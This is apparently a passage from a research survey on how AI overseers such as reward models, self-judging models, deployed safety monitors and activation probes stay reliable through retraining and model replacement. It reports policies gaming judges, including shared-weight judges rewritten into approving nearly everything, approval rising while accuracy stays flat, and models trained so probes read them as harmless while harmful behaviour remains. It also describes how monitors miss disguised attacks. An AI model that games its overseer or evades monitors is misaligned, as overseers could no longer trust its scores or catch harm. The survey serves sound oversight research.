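*Intercept correction* fits only $a$ and keeps $b = 1$. *Recalibration* here means fitting both, and *refitting* means estimating all the model's coefficients again.

In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared these methods for predicting the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted a model to 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015 and tested each version on the next quarter's patients. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths. In the table, a perfectly calibrated model would have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, and a model with a higher AUC ranks patients by risk more accurately.

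| Update each quarter | Values fitted | Brier score | AUC | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | -0.754 | 0.791 |
| Intercept correction | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | -0.472 | 0.758 |
| Recalibration | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | -0.451 | 0.771 |
| Refitting, newest quarter only | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | -1.835 | 0.021 |
| Refitting, newest quarter and seven older ones | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | -0.504 | 0.761 |

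Refitting on one quarter's data gave the worst ranking and calibration, because 60 deaths are too few to estimate 15 values reliably. With seven older quarters added, refitting did as well as intercept correction. Recalibration also improved with the older data, and its slope rose to 0.917.

With enough new data, refitting can do better than simpler updates. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, a study of early pregnancy, the Brier score on later patients fell from 0.172 to 0.165 with intercept correction, 0.158 with recalibration and 0.157 with refitting. A statistical procedure for choosing between the methods selected refitting, although recalibration alone achieved most of the improvement.

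Ranking measures can miss this kind of drift. In simulations where the event rate changed, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that a model that was never updated kept ranking patients well while its calibration intercept moved further from zero each period. When the rate stayed constant, updating the model made its calibration slightly worse than leaving it alone.

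These studies compare how much of a model to update, not which weights to start from. They suggest that a company with only a few new labels should adjust its overseer's probabilities before retraining the whole network. For a monitor or process reward model, both $a$ and $b$ matter. For a reward model that compares answers to the same prompt, $a$ cancels and only the scale $b$ matters. The analogy to medical risk scores is limited because patients don't change to get a better score, whereas a policy learns to exploit ranking errors that recalibration doesn't fix.

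### Calibration over many rounds

No published study seems to have tracked calibration over many rounds of retraining a reward model while the policy changed. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) came close, but its robot behaviour came from a fixed dataset rather than a changing policy. It updated small reward models for simulated robots one comparison at a time, up to 60 comparisons, and measured expected calibration error and the Brier score. The paper's method learned from only the newest comparison at each step, while the alternatives trained on all the data so far. The paper's method had the lowest calibration error and the second-lowest Brier score. However, the calibration test covered one task with three seeds, and the methods differed in much more than their use of old data.

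*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) kept the overseer fixed while the policy changed. Over 100 training steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured on 25,600 answers with known solutions. A frozen overseer can therefore stay calibrated for a short run, unlike the frozen Game24 critic.

A researcher could make the missing measurement in Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, because its simulated labeller can judge any pair of answers. After each round, the researcher would collect new comparisons from the current policy and use them to measure the ECE and accuracy of two reward models, one trained from scratch and one warm-started, both on the same cumulative data. Scoring one fixed set of outputs with every model would also show how far the scores' zero point and scale had moved.

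## Overseers that share weights or labels with the policy

Calibration can drift whenever a developer updates or replaces the overseer. If one model both writes the answers and judges them, every policy update also changes the overseer.

Suppose a company's assistant marks its own answers out of 10, and training raises the marks. The marks can rise in two ways without the answers getting better. In *exploitation*, the policy learns to write more of the answers that the judge has always marked too highly. In *rewriting*, updating the policy also changes the judge, so an answer that would have scored 4 last week now scores 7. Exploitation can happen with any imperfect overseer, but rewriting requires the policy and judge to share weights that training can change.

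Let $\theta$ be the shared weights before an update and $\theta'$ the weights after it. The change in the average score splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}[r_{\theta}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta}}[r_{\theta}]}_{\text{new answers, old judge}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta'}}[r_{\theta'} - r_{\theta}]}_{\text{new answers, change of judge}}$$

If the average mark rises from 6 to 9 but a saved copy of the old judge gives the new answers 7.5, half of the rise comes from the change of judge. The other half could be real improvement or exploitation of the judge's flaws, and distinguishing them requires evidence from outside the model. A change of judge isn't always harmful, since the new marks could be more accurate.

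A policy and its overseer can also share labels. If the old overseer labels the data used to train the next one, the new overseer can inherit its errors even if the two share no weights.

### Separating exploitation from rewriting

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) separated the two failures in Scale-RAE, an image generator built around a language model. The language model can read the generator's internal representation of an image before it becomes pixels. Chen and Pan asked the language model whether the image matched the prompt and used the strength of its "yes" as the reward.

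The experiment varied the reward and the weights used for scoring in a two-by-two design. The reward was either this judgement or a control, which measured how well the generator could restore a noised copy of its own image. The scoring used either the shared weights, which changed with the policy, or a frozen copy of the original weights. In all four conditions, the policy trained the same small set of added weights (an *adapter*) for 2,000 steps, with five random seeds. The training code blocked the reward's gradient from reaching the judge, so a shared judge could change only as a side effect of the policy's update.

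The table shows the change on GenEval, a benchmark that tests whether images contain what the prompt asked for, and how varied the images were afterwards.

| Reward | Weights used for scoring | GenEval (points) | Variety (original = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | Frozen | -7.6 | 0.91 |
| Match to the prompt | Shared | -9.4 | 0.85 |
| Restoring a noisy image | Frozen | -0.3 | 0.60 |
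| Restoring a noisy image | Shared | -0.2 | 0.56 |

Training couldn't rewrite the frozen judge, so the loss of 7.6 points is evidence of exploitation. To test for rewriting, Chen and Pan prepared 300 prompts before training, each with one good and one bad image, and scored them throughout the run. The frozen judge's AUC, its chance of ranking the good image higher, necessarily stayed at 0.812. The shared judge's AUC fell to a median of 0.630, with individual seeds ranging from 0.610 to 0.669. Since guessing gives 0.5, the shared judge lost more than half of its advantage over chance.

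Rewriting also widened the gap between the judge's scores and those of three separate models trained on human preferences for images. The gap was larger in all five shared runs than in any of the five frozen runs, which would happen by chance 1 time in 252.

Freezing the judge would have prevented less than a fifth of the GenEval loss. In a related experiment, it prevented about half of the decline in the outside models' scores, so the relative importance of the two failures depends on the measure. Neither failure produced visibly broken images. For example, a white truck became a van, but the picture was still clear. In a blind test on 100 prompts, people who expressed a preference said the original model's image matched the prompt better 68% of the time against the frozen-judge policy and 74% against the shared-judge policy. They had no clear preference about visual quality.

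The frozen judge also became less reliable as the policy changed. Its rank correlation with the outside models, measured on the policy's current images, fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during the run.

### Refreshing the judge on its own labels

When a judge becomes stale, an obvious response is to update it on the policy's newest images. Chen and Pan tried this over five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, the judge labelled images from the current policy, trained on those labels, and was frozen again.

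Each refresh restored some agreement with the outside models, but less each time. Median agreement peaked at 0.50 after the first refresh and at only 0.19 after the fourth. After each peak, it fell again before the round ended. The experiment used three seeds. The judge received current images throughout, so it had recent data but no source of labels that could correct it.

The temporary recoveries are harder to explain, because the labels contained no outside information. One possible explanation, which Chen and Pan did not test, is that the judge was still right about most of the new images, and training on its own verdicts made its scores for similar images more consistent.

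### A locked judge with a few outside scores

The repair has two parts, one for each failure. The judge shares the policy's changing weights for the first 250 steps, and then the training code saves a copy of them and uses it for all later scoring. This *locked judge* takes little extra memory because only the adapter is saved twice. The outside models then score about one image in sixteen, and their score replaces the judge's.

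Chen and Pan lock the judge late so that it can follow the policy's early changes. Locking alone removed 89% of the extra gap that shared weights had caused between the judge's scores and those given by outside models. But the outside models' scores still fell by 0.54 standardised points, almost as much as with a judge frozen from the start (0.58). These two falls are too close to show that the delay helps.

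With a locked judge, having outside models score one image in sixteen reduced the remaining decline from 0.54 to 0.03. With a shared judge, the decline was still 0.27 when the outside models scored one image in four.

A KL penalty did not work as a substitute. Chen and Pan tried seven penalty strengths, including zero, with five seeds each. No run both learned as much as the locked judge with outside scores and kept the outside scores from falling. But these runs used the shared judge, so they don't show what a penalty would add to a locked one.

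In the full method, the judge also scores each image at several levels of added noise, which makes it harder for the policy to get a high score from one lucky detail. A controller chooses which images to send for outside scoring. It compares the locked judge with the version that is still changing, and when the two diverge, it sends the three images whose scores have risen most. With a budget of one in sixteen images, this happens on roughly a quarter of steps. The controller also uses the outside scores to adjust the judge's scores for the other nine images in the group.

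Chen and Pan compared the method with a separate vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that scored every image. They also repeated the main comparisons on a second generator, Show-o2.

| Source of reward | Images scored outside | GenEval, Scale-RAE | GenEval, Show-o2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 49.5 | 73.0 |
| Locked judge alone | None | 44.9 | 69.4 |
| Three outside models | All | 51.5 | 74.3 |
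| Separate vision-language judge | All | 56.0 | 76.8 |
| Locked judge with outside scores | 1 in 16 | 54.4 | 75.5 |
| Full method | 1 in 16 | 60.2 | 79.2 |

The full method beat the separate judge on both generators, and took 2.9 seconds per step on Scale-RAE instead of 10.4. People chose its images as the better match in 61% of decided comparisons. But simply combining a locked judge with outside scores did worse than the separate judge. The rest of the improvement came from choosing the images well and from scoring noisy versions, which relies on how image generators work.

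When the three outside models scored every image, the average score they gave rose the most (1.39 points, against 0.34 with the full method), but the GenEval score was nearly 9 points lower than with the full method. The outside models also have weaknesses, and a policy trained only on their scores probably exploited them.

### Language models that mark themselves

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Cohere. They turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer has exactly three bullet points. The model wrote an answer, judged it against each question, and received a reward based on the share of questions the answer passed.

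Without safeguards, accuracy on IFEval, an instruction-following test that a program can score, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this failure *always-yes collapse* because the judge comes to approve nearly everything. They attribute it to two causes. First, a model tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it produces most easily, which leaves blind spots to exploit. Second, an update to the shared weights can raise the reward by rewriting the judge to be more lenient.

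A comparison in the same paper suggests that updating the judge along with the policy caused much of the damage. When a frozen copy of the initial model served as the judge, the policy scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it had started. The frozen judge was too weak to improve the policy, but it didn't ruin the policy either. The runs had different lengths and were not designed as a matched pair, so this is weaker evidence than the image experiment. Policies trained with larger, separate judges did far better, scoring 84.2% with a 20-billion-parameter judge and 85.0% with a 120-billion-parameter judge after 500 steps.

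The paper's stabiliser keeps the weights shared and adds three safeguards:

- The judge answers each question several times, and the training code uses the share of "yes" votes.
- The model also trains as a judge, on examples with known correct labels ("gold" labels) and on its own recent answers where the votes were clear.
- A penalty lowers the chance of a "yes" on questions that drew at least one "yes" vote in answers that failed the checklist overall.

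With gold labels, three votes and a strong penalty, the IFEval score reached 74.77%. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.56%, adding the recent answers raised it to 76.27%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.02%. The final score is about 3 points above the starting model's, compared with a gain of 10 or 11 points with the separate judges. All the stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would keep working for the 400 steps over which the unprotected model declined.

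The recent answers have the model's own labels, like the refreshes in the image experiment. These answers helped here, but they were used alongside gold labels that could correct the judge. Dash and colleagues list the need for gold labels as a limitation of the method.

Separate weights don't prevent exploitation in language models either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on school mathematics problems, using their own verdicts as the reward. The judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94% while true accuracy stayed near 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge and judges from other model families also accepted more of the later wrong answers. Even a panel that required three families to agree accepted 55% of the wrong answers. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the correct answer, the judge's approval did not become inflated.

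Making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the policy's reduced its rate of accepting wrong answers from 72% to about 1%. This worked because the judge could solve most of the problems itself, whereas the policy, by design, had to answer without reasoning. When the judge can't solve a problem, its own answer offers much less protection.

Studies without a separate judge for comparison are harder to interpret. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model judged its own moral arguments during training and became more decisive but easier to sway. The paper acknowledges that without a comparison run using a fixed judge, its results can't show whether self-judgement caused this or whether any reward for good arguments would have done the same.

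### One adapter for coding and judging

Sharing weights might harm the policy even if the reward can't be corrupted. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with rewards from unit tests, which changes to the model's weights can't alter. In one condition, the model trained only on writing programs, while in the other, the same adapter also learned to pick the better of two programs and to repair failed ones.

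After five rounds of training, the second model's KL divergence from the original was 0.0822, 34 times that of the model trained only on programs (0.0024). By round six, the average length of its training solutions had fallen from 185 tokens to 86. It passed more of its training problems than before, but at round five it solved 77.1% of HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, while the original and the model trained only on programs both solved 79.6%.

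The benchmark gap is about four problems out of 164, from a single seed. The larger drift is clearer, but the experiment doesn't show that judging caused it. Repair examples had twenty times the weight of comparisons, and the researchers left out the task of judging a single program. The second model also received more updates, with no control run of equal length. The result is best read as a warning about training one small set of weights on several different tasks. Batjargal and Tomuro suggest separate adapters on a shared base model, which would keep most of the memory saving, but they did not test this.

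### The case for sharing

Using one model as both policy and overseer saves the memory and computation of a second. Unlike a frozen overseer, a shared model could also improve at oversight as the policy learns, since a policy that learns more physics should become better at checking physics. *Kimi K2* similarly trains its critic on checkable work and uses it to judge essays, in the hope that the improvement carries over.

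He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-CoE*, report gains from a shared model on scientific questions. The model has two roles. As a solver it writes several solutions to a question, and as a verifier it writes several *strategies* for checking them, such as testing whether the units agree or working backwards from the answer. Training has two stages:

1. On up to 4,000 questions with known answers, a solution earns a reward if it is correct. A strategy earns more the more wrong solutions it rejects, but is penalised if it rejects a correct one.
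2. On 18,000 or 30,000 questions without answers, a solution's reward is the share of strategies it passes. Solutions that pass at least 80% count as correct when the training code scores the strategies.

The second stage could easily end up producing only strategies that approve everything, so it also rewards strategies for differing from one another while staying on topic. A fixed embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, measures how much the strategies differ and how well they stay on topic.

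Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 61.62% to 65.66%, or about eight more correct answers. A newer 9-billion-parameter model lost two points on the same test after the second stage. Qwen3-8B also improved from 63.19% to 64.34% on the broader MMLU-Pro and from 31.76% to 33.10% on a physics benchmark. The large model that graded the physics answers had also supplied verdicts during training, so exploitation could account for some of that gain.

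Sci-CoE shares only part of its overseer with the policy. The 8-billion-parameter policy writes the strategies for checking solutions, but a fixed 235-billion-parameter model applies them and decides whether each solution passes. When He and colleagues made the policy apply its own strategies, GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell to 59.60%, below that of the untrained model. Among runs using the same simple reward, accuracy was 63.13% with the labelled stage and 58.08% without it.

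When the large model judged solutions directly, without written strategies, accuracy was also 58.08%. The strategies therefore seem to help, as long as another model applies them. These differences amount to between four and ten questions. On MMLU-Pro, all three weakened versions stayed within about a quarter of a point of the untrained model.

The evidence that the shared model's judgement improved along with its ability is weak. Its scores on three verification benchmarks rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The gains in Sci-CoE are better evidence for letting a policy help write the tests, with fixed outside sources of judgement, than for letting it grade its own work.

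### A fresh start on the old judge's labels

A company whose judge has deteriorated could load the original base model and train a new judge on the old one's verdicts. The new network would inherit no weights, but its target would still be the old judge. With squared error,

$$\arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x,y) - r_{\text{old}}(x,y))^2\big] = r_{\text{old}}$$

on the answers in the training data. The starting weights don't appear in the solution, so they matter only to the extent that training fails to reach it, or on answers that the data don't cover.

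A new judge trained on an old judge's labels can sometimes become more accurate than the old judge by not fitting those labels perfectly. Suppose the old judge labels 1,000 pairs of answers and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are random, the new judge can learn the general pattern without learning the errors. But if all 200 come from favouring confident wrong answers, the new judge will probably learn to favour them too. Policy training makes this kind of error more likely, because it pushes the policy towards answers that the judge consistently overrates. A test set labelled by the old judge would not reveal the problem, since a perfect copy of the old judge would score 100%.

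Retraining from scratch is more useful against rewriting, provided the labels come from before the damage. If the company saved the judge at step 250 and the shared version became too lenient by step 2,000, labels from the saved copy would not reflect the later leniency. But the company could then use the saved copy itself, as Chen and Pan do, instead of training a new judge.

None of these experiments compares fresh and warm starts on self-made labels. In the image study, the refreshes updated the existing judge, so the fall in peak agreement from 0.50 to 0.19 reflects both inherited weights and inherited labels. The argument above suggests that a fresh start would have done little to remove the blind spots. Switching to a different base model might not remove them either, since the wrong answers in Zhou's study also fooled judges from other model families.

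A company that can make only one change should get some labels from a source other than the old judge rather than reset the judge's weights. Human labels or exact checks are the safest source, since another model may share the old judge's errors. Once the data contain corrections, the starting weights matter again, because a judge trained from its old weights, unlike one trained from scratch, has to unlearn its old mistakes.

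## Deployed monitors over successive updates

A monitor that only screens traffic avoids one problem of the overseers described so far, because developers don't train the assistant to score well on it. It still becomes less accurate over time as users bring new kinds of request, attackers look for requests that it misses, and the company changes its rules. The company also has few labels for the monitor's worst errors, since a harmful request that gets through triggers no alert.

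Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a small increase in the false-alarm rate can stop many more harmless messages. Suppose an assistant receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 0.1% of harmless ones stops 90 harmful messages and about 1,000 harmless ones. If an update raises these rates to 95% and 0.2%, the monitor stops five more harmful messages and about 1,000 more harmless ones. To compare two versions fairly, a developer should set both to the same false-alarm rate on current traffic and see which catches more harmful messages.

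*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for detecting cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini by giving each type of error an explicit weight. False alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, while false alarms on legitimate security questions that resemble attacks count less than missed attacks.

### Six updates at Sangfor

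Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese security company, has an unusually well-documented monitor, which it calls a guardrail. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes six updates to this 1.7-billion-parameter model between April and June 2026. Each update responded to a threat that the previous version had let through. Three of the threats were familiar harmful requests disguised in new ways. The other three were kinds of content missing from the training data: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

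An update goes as follows:

1. Sangfor's security staff confirm the threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples (about 2 hours).
2. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful (5 hours). For a new kind of content, the harmless half covers the same topic, such as advice against gambling, so that the monitor can't rely on the topic alone.
3. An automated process removes faulty examples, and the deployed monitor judges each remaining one eight times. The process keeps every example that the monitor ever got wrong or was unsure about, plus a sample of the easy ones (3 hours).
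4. A new monitor trains from the base model on the examples kept from all rounds so far (6 hours on eight H100 GPUs).
5. The new monitor's F1 scores determine what happens next.

The F1 score combines missed threats and false alarms in one number, usually given as a percentage:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts harmful inputs caught, $FP$ harmless inputs flagged and $FN$ harmful inputs missed. Sangfor deploys the new monitor if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system writes new data. In all other cases, the monitor gets an extra stage of reinforcement learning on the accumulated data and another test. A threat that fails twice goes to human staff.

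Four of the six updates took about 16 hours each, while the first and fifth needed the extra stage and took about 24. Sangfor's earlier manual process took 40 to 90 hours per threat. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats, including these six, without passing them to staff.

| Threat | Update | F1, original monitor | F1 when added | F1 after sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disguise | 1 | 72.68 | 96.65 | 96.24 |
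| False territorial claims | 2 | 21.56 | 98.98 | 99.12 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 3 | 60.96 | 99.21 | 99.22 |
| Help with gambling | 4 | 52.42 | 98.61 | 98.20 |
| Second disguise | 5 | 84.13 | 98.44 | 97.87 |
| Third disguise | 6 | 57.95 | 97.00 | 97.00 |

Scores on the early threats stayed near their initial levels through the sixth update. Over the whole period, scores on five of six general safety benchmarks rose, and the score on the other fell by a quarter of a point.

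A monitor can have a high F1 score and still raise many false alarms. The original monitor had an F1 score of 84 on the second disguise, even though it flagged 66.9% of the harmless examples written in the same form. It already caught 97.4% of the harmful ones, so the fifth update helped mainly by cutting false alarms to 1.7%. For gambling, detection rose from 42.6% to 98.9% and false alarms fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

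Even a 1.5% false-alarm rate could be too high in practice. About half of the gambling test set is harmless, but if only one gambling-related message in 1,000 were harmful, the same rates would produce about 15 false alarms for every correct one. The false-alarm rate on real traffic may be lower, because the test set deliberately includes harmless messages that an earlier version had wrongly flagged.

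Ming and colleagues also tested the monitor on three sets of published attacks, where the final version had F1 scores of 92 to 97. These sets contain no harmless examples, so false alarms can't lower the scores. The scores correspond to catching 86% to 94% of the attacks.

### What a fresh start leaves behind

Ming and colleagues train each version of the monitor from the base model so that they can discard a bad round by reverting, with nothing carried forward. Their paper's overview contradicts this by describing the deployed monitor as the starting point for training, but the training section and the experimental setup both describe a fresh start from Qwen3-1.7B. These later sections are more reliable because they are more specific and give the reason for the choice.

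A company that saves every version of its monitor can also undo a warm-started update if it notices the problem before the next update. Fresh starts help more when the company notices later, because it can delete the bad examples and retrain once. With warm starts, it would have to return to the last good version and repeat every later update.

A faulty monitor's effects can remain even after retraining from scratch, because each deployed monitor helps select the next round's training data. A faulty third version would have influenced which examples the fourth update kept. The choice of examples has a large effect. When Ming and colleagues kept only those that the deployed monitor found hard, the gambling score fell from 98.6 to 90.1 and false alarms rose from 1.5% to 8.8%. To remove the effects of a bad round completely, Sangfor would also have to repeat the later selections.

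Retraining on all the data was practical here because the updates were small. The original monitor had about 200,000 training records, and each update kept 2,000 to 2,800 new ones. If every retraining included the original records, each update lengthened training by only about 1%. Training took 6 of the 16 hours, so even if a warm start had taken no time, the other 10 hours of work would have remained.

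Every update also replayed the earlier threats, so the stable scores don't show that fresh starts prevent forgetting. The deployment rule doesn't guarantee stability over many updates either. It compares each version only with the one before, so the score on a threat could fall 5 points in each of five updates and every version would still pass. In practice, the first threat's score never fell below 95.2, but also comparing it with its original score would reveal a gradual decline.

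### Small updates to the same monitor

By contrast, the monitor in *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) keeps its existing weights and learns to detect new attacks through small low-rank modules, like those that Marta and colleagues added to robot reward models. The monitor is a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 model. It updates only when an input looks unfamiliar, meaning that the input's internal representation is farther from both the average safe and the average unsafe training prompt than a threshold set on the training data.

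Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on ten kinds of attack. For each, they gave the monitor about 50 examples one at a time and held out 50 others for testing. AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38), while Llama Guard, updated in the same way, took a median of four. After the last update, AdaptiveGuard's median F1 on 954 ordinary prompts resembling its original training data was 85%, and it had moved by no more than 0.4 points during the updates. Updating all the weights instead left F1 at 80%, with the same median detection rate of 100%. Limiting how much of the network changed reduced forgetting, at least over short runs.

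The 85% figure applies to a monitor that has learned one new kind of attack, because in the main tests Yang and colleagues reloaded the same starting weights before each kind. They also trained a single monitor on all ten kinds in sequence, and it caught every held-out attack. But they tested it on each kind just after it had trained on that kind, so the result doesn't show whether it still recognised the first kind after learning the tenth.

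The attack tests also contain no harmless prompts in the same unusual forms, so a monitor that flagged everything unfamiliar would get a perfect score. Sangfor's matched harmless examples are a better test of whether an update has taught the monitor to recognise harm.

Ming and colleagues found that their Sangfor monitor scored higher than AdaptiveGuard on all six Sangfor threats. The comparison doesn't test fresh starts against warm starts. On false territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, AdaptiveGuard's detector never fired because the text looked ordinary, so the monitor never updated. Its scores of 18.80 and 70.05 on those threats reflect missed detection rather than the choice of starting weights.

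For the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20% to 60% of the new examples. Ming and colleagues still gave AdaptiveGuard the whole batch, and it scored between 86.35 and 94.49. These results are more informative, but the two systems still differed in how many weights they trained and how they selected and reused data.

Sangfor could isolate the effect of the starting weights with material it already has. It would train two versions of the sixth monitor, one starting from the base model and one from version five, on the same cumulative data for the same number of steps. It would then set both to the same false-alarm rate on recent harmless traffic and compare how many threats of each kind they caught.

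### Changing the rules and regenerating the data

Anthropic builds its training data from written rules, whereas Sangfor builds its new training data from examples of a threat. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a *constitution* that lists kinds of content that are permitted (such as explaining school chemistry) or restricted (such as obtaining restricted chemicals). A language model generates requests and answers for every category, and other programs vary their wording, language and format. Anthropic then fine-tunes one model to check users' inputs and another to check the assistant's outputs as they appear.

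When a new threat emerges or the policy changes, Anthropic can edit the rules, generate new data and train again. This avoids training on old labels that contradict a new rule, because the new data is labeled under the new rule. The quality of the data still depends on how well the rules distinguish allowed content from prohibited content and how faithfully the language model follows them.

The first version was impractical because it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, although participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it without finding a general way around it. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and varied the training data more. They also reset the thresholds to catch the most attacks while meeting three limits on false alarms, including an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on ordinary multi-turn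 conversations.

The new version blocked 95% of held-out attacks, compared with 14% for the assistant without classifiers, and raised refusals on Claude.ai by only 0.38 percentage points. It covered only chemical weapons, whereas the first version also covered biological, radiological and nuclear ones. With the original, broader rules, the improved method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, which is a fairer figure to compare with 44%.

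Anthropic fine-tuned the first classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the new ones from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the new classifiers did not start from the old ones' weights. Their improvement shows how much an update can gain from better data and thresholds. Without a warm-started version for comparison, we cannot tell whether the old weights would have helped.

### Monitors inside the model they watch

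A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model computes these numbers anyway, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute. A linear probe scores an activation vector $h$ as $w^\top h + b$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned.

Probes are now part of production monitors. In Cunningham, Wei and colleagues' *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a linear probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier checking every exchange.

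Unlike a monitor that reads text, a probe can stop working when the company replaces the assistant, because the new model may represent the same messages differently. Cunningham and colleagues analysed a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 but deployed one that reads Sonnet 4.5's activations. They don't report how the older probe would perform on the newer model.

Probes can also become less accurate while the model stays the same, for example when prompts get longer. Kramár and colleagues found that one probe design flagged 1.9% of short harmless coding prompts but 44% of very long ones. Training an existing design on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short prompts flagged 1.2% of the long harmless ones, so the redesign avoided most of that cost.

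### Reusing a probe or refitting it

The starting weights hardly matter for a linear probe with a convex loss if training runs to completion, as with the logistic regression that Ash and Adams tested. So the practical choice is between reusing the old probe unchanged and fitting a probe to the new model's activations.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested whether probes trained on four base models from the Qwen and Llama families could be reused on their successors. Each base model had a chat successor and a reasoning successor, the latter fine-tuned on text from DeepSeek-R1. Tsatsos trained the probes to detect harmful requests from the base models' activations on 450 prompts, then applied them unchanged to the successors. Their AUC on held-out types of prompt changed by between -0.011 and +0.027.

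The probes still worked even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. If the two groups of prompts formed equal, round clouds, a probe would keep a share $\cos\theta$ of the available separation after a rotation of angle $\theta$, or 87% at 30 degrees. On the reasoning models, the reused probes kept 88% to 98%, more than $\cos\theta$ in every family. Part of the rotation was probably in directions that the probe ignores. A developer should therefore test the probe itself instead of inferring its accuracy from how far the model's representations have moved.

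Probes trained on the successor still outperformed reused ones in all eight cases, with AUCs 0.006 to 0.033 higher. Thresholds also transferred worse than rankings. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. A company that checked only AUC would have missed this increase in false alarms.

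Reuse is harder between unrelated models, whose activations may not even have the same number of dimensions. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, connected six models from four families by running 600 unlabelled sentences through each pair. With $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the old and new models' centred activations on sentence $i$, and assuming equal dimensions for simplicity, they looked for the rotation that best aligns the two:

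$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \sum_i \lVert R a_i - b_i \rVert^2$$

The old probe's weights $w$ then become $Rw$ on the new model. On three tasks that depend only on the input, such as recognising an unsafe prompt, the transferred probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained directly on the new model. More flexible mappings matched the activations more closely but transferred the probes less well, because they shrank some of the directions the probes needed.

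Transfer worked less well for predicting what the model itself would do. When predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user, logistic-regression probes had an AUC of 0.82 on the models they were trained on and 0.62 after transfer. Part of the loss arose because different models changed their answers on different prompts, so a correct label for the old model could be wrong for the new one. Like a value critic, whose targets also change with the policy, such a probe needs new labels as well as new weights.

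Alpman and Altun recommend refitting the probe on the new model whenever the original labelled texts are still available, since this takes little compute and usually works better. Transferring the old probe is more useful when a company has deleted those texts or can't share them. In their tests, a transferred probe did only as well as one fitted on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the new model, depending on the task. When they set both probes to a 5% false-alarm rate on harmless prompts from the same benchmark, the transferred probe caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts and the refitted one caught 86.0%.

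The refitted probe still needed its threshold reset. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold using harmless prompts from a different dataset, the false-alarm rate rose to 31% for the transferred probe and 27% for the refitted one. To set the threshold, the company needs recent harmless traffic from the service that the probe will monitor.

A company could also plan for replacement by training probes on a representation that several models share. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), each model has an adapter that translates its activations into a common form. Probes trained on four models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on a fifth, without being refitted. The developer still has to train an adapter for each new model.

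All these tests assume that nobody trained the new model to lower the probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) examines what happens when a developer does. With frozen probes, training moved the model's activations to the side the probes classified as harmless, but harmful behaviour largely remained. When the researchers kept updating the probes from their previous weights during training, harmful answers became much less common, and a newly fitted probe could still detect harmful content after training. A company that uses its deployment probe as a training signal therefore can't rely on the evidence for reusing probes, and should at least refit the probe on the trained model before release.

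## Keeping an overseer reliable across many rounds

Several precautions, including refitting a probe before release, work whether the overseer keeps its old weights or starts fresh. The most basic is an *anchor*, a source of judgement that neither the policy nor the overseer can change, such as human labels, an exact checker or a fixed test set.

### Labels from outside the loop

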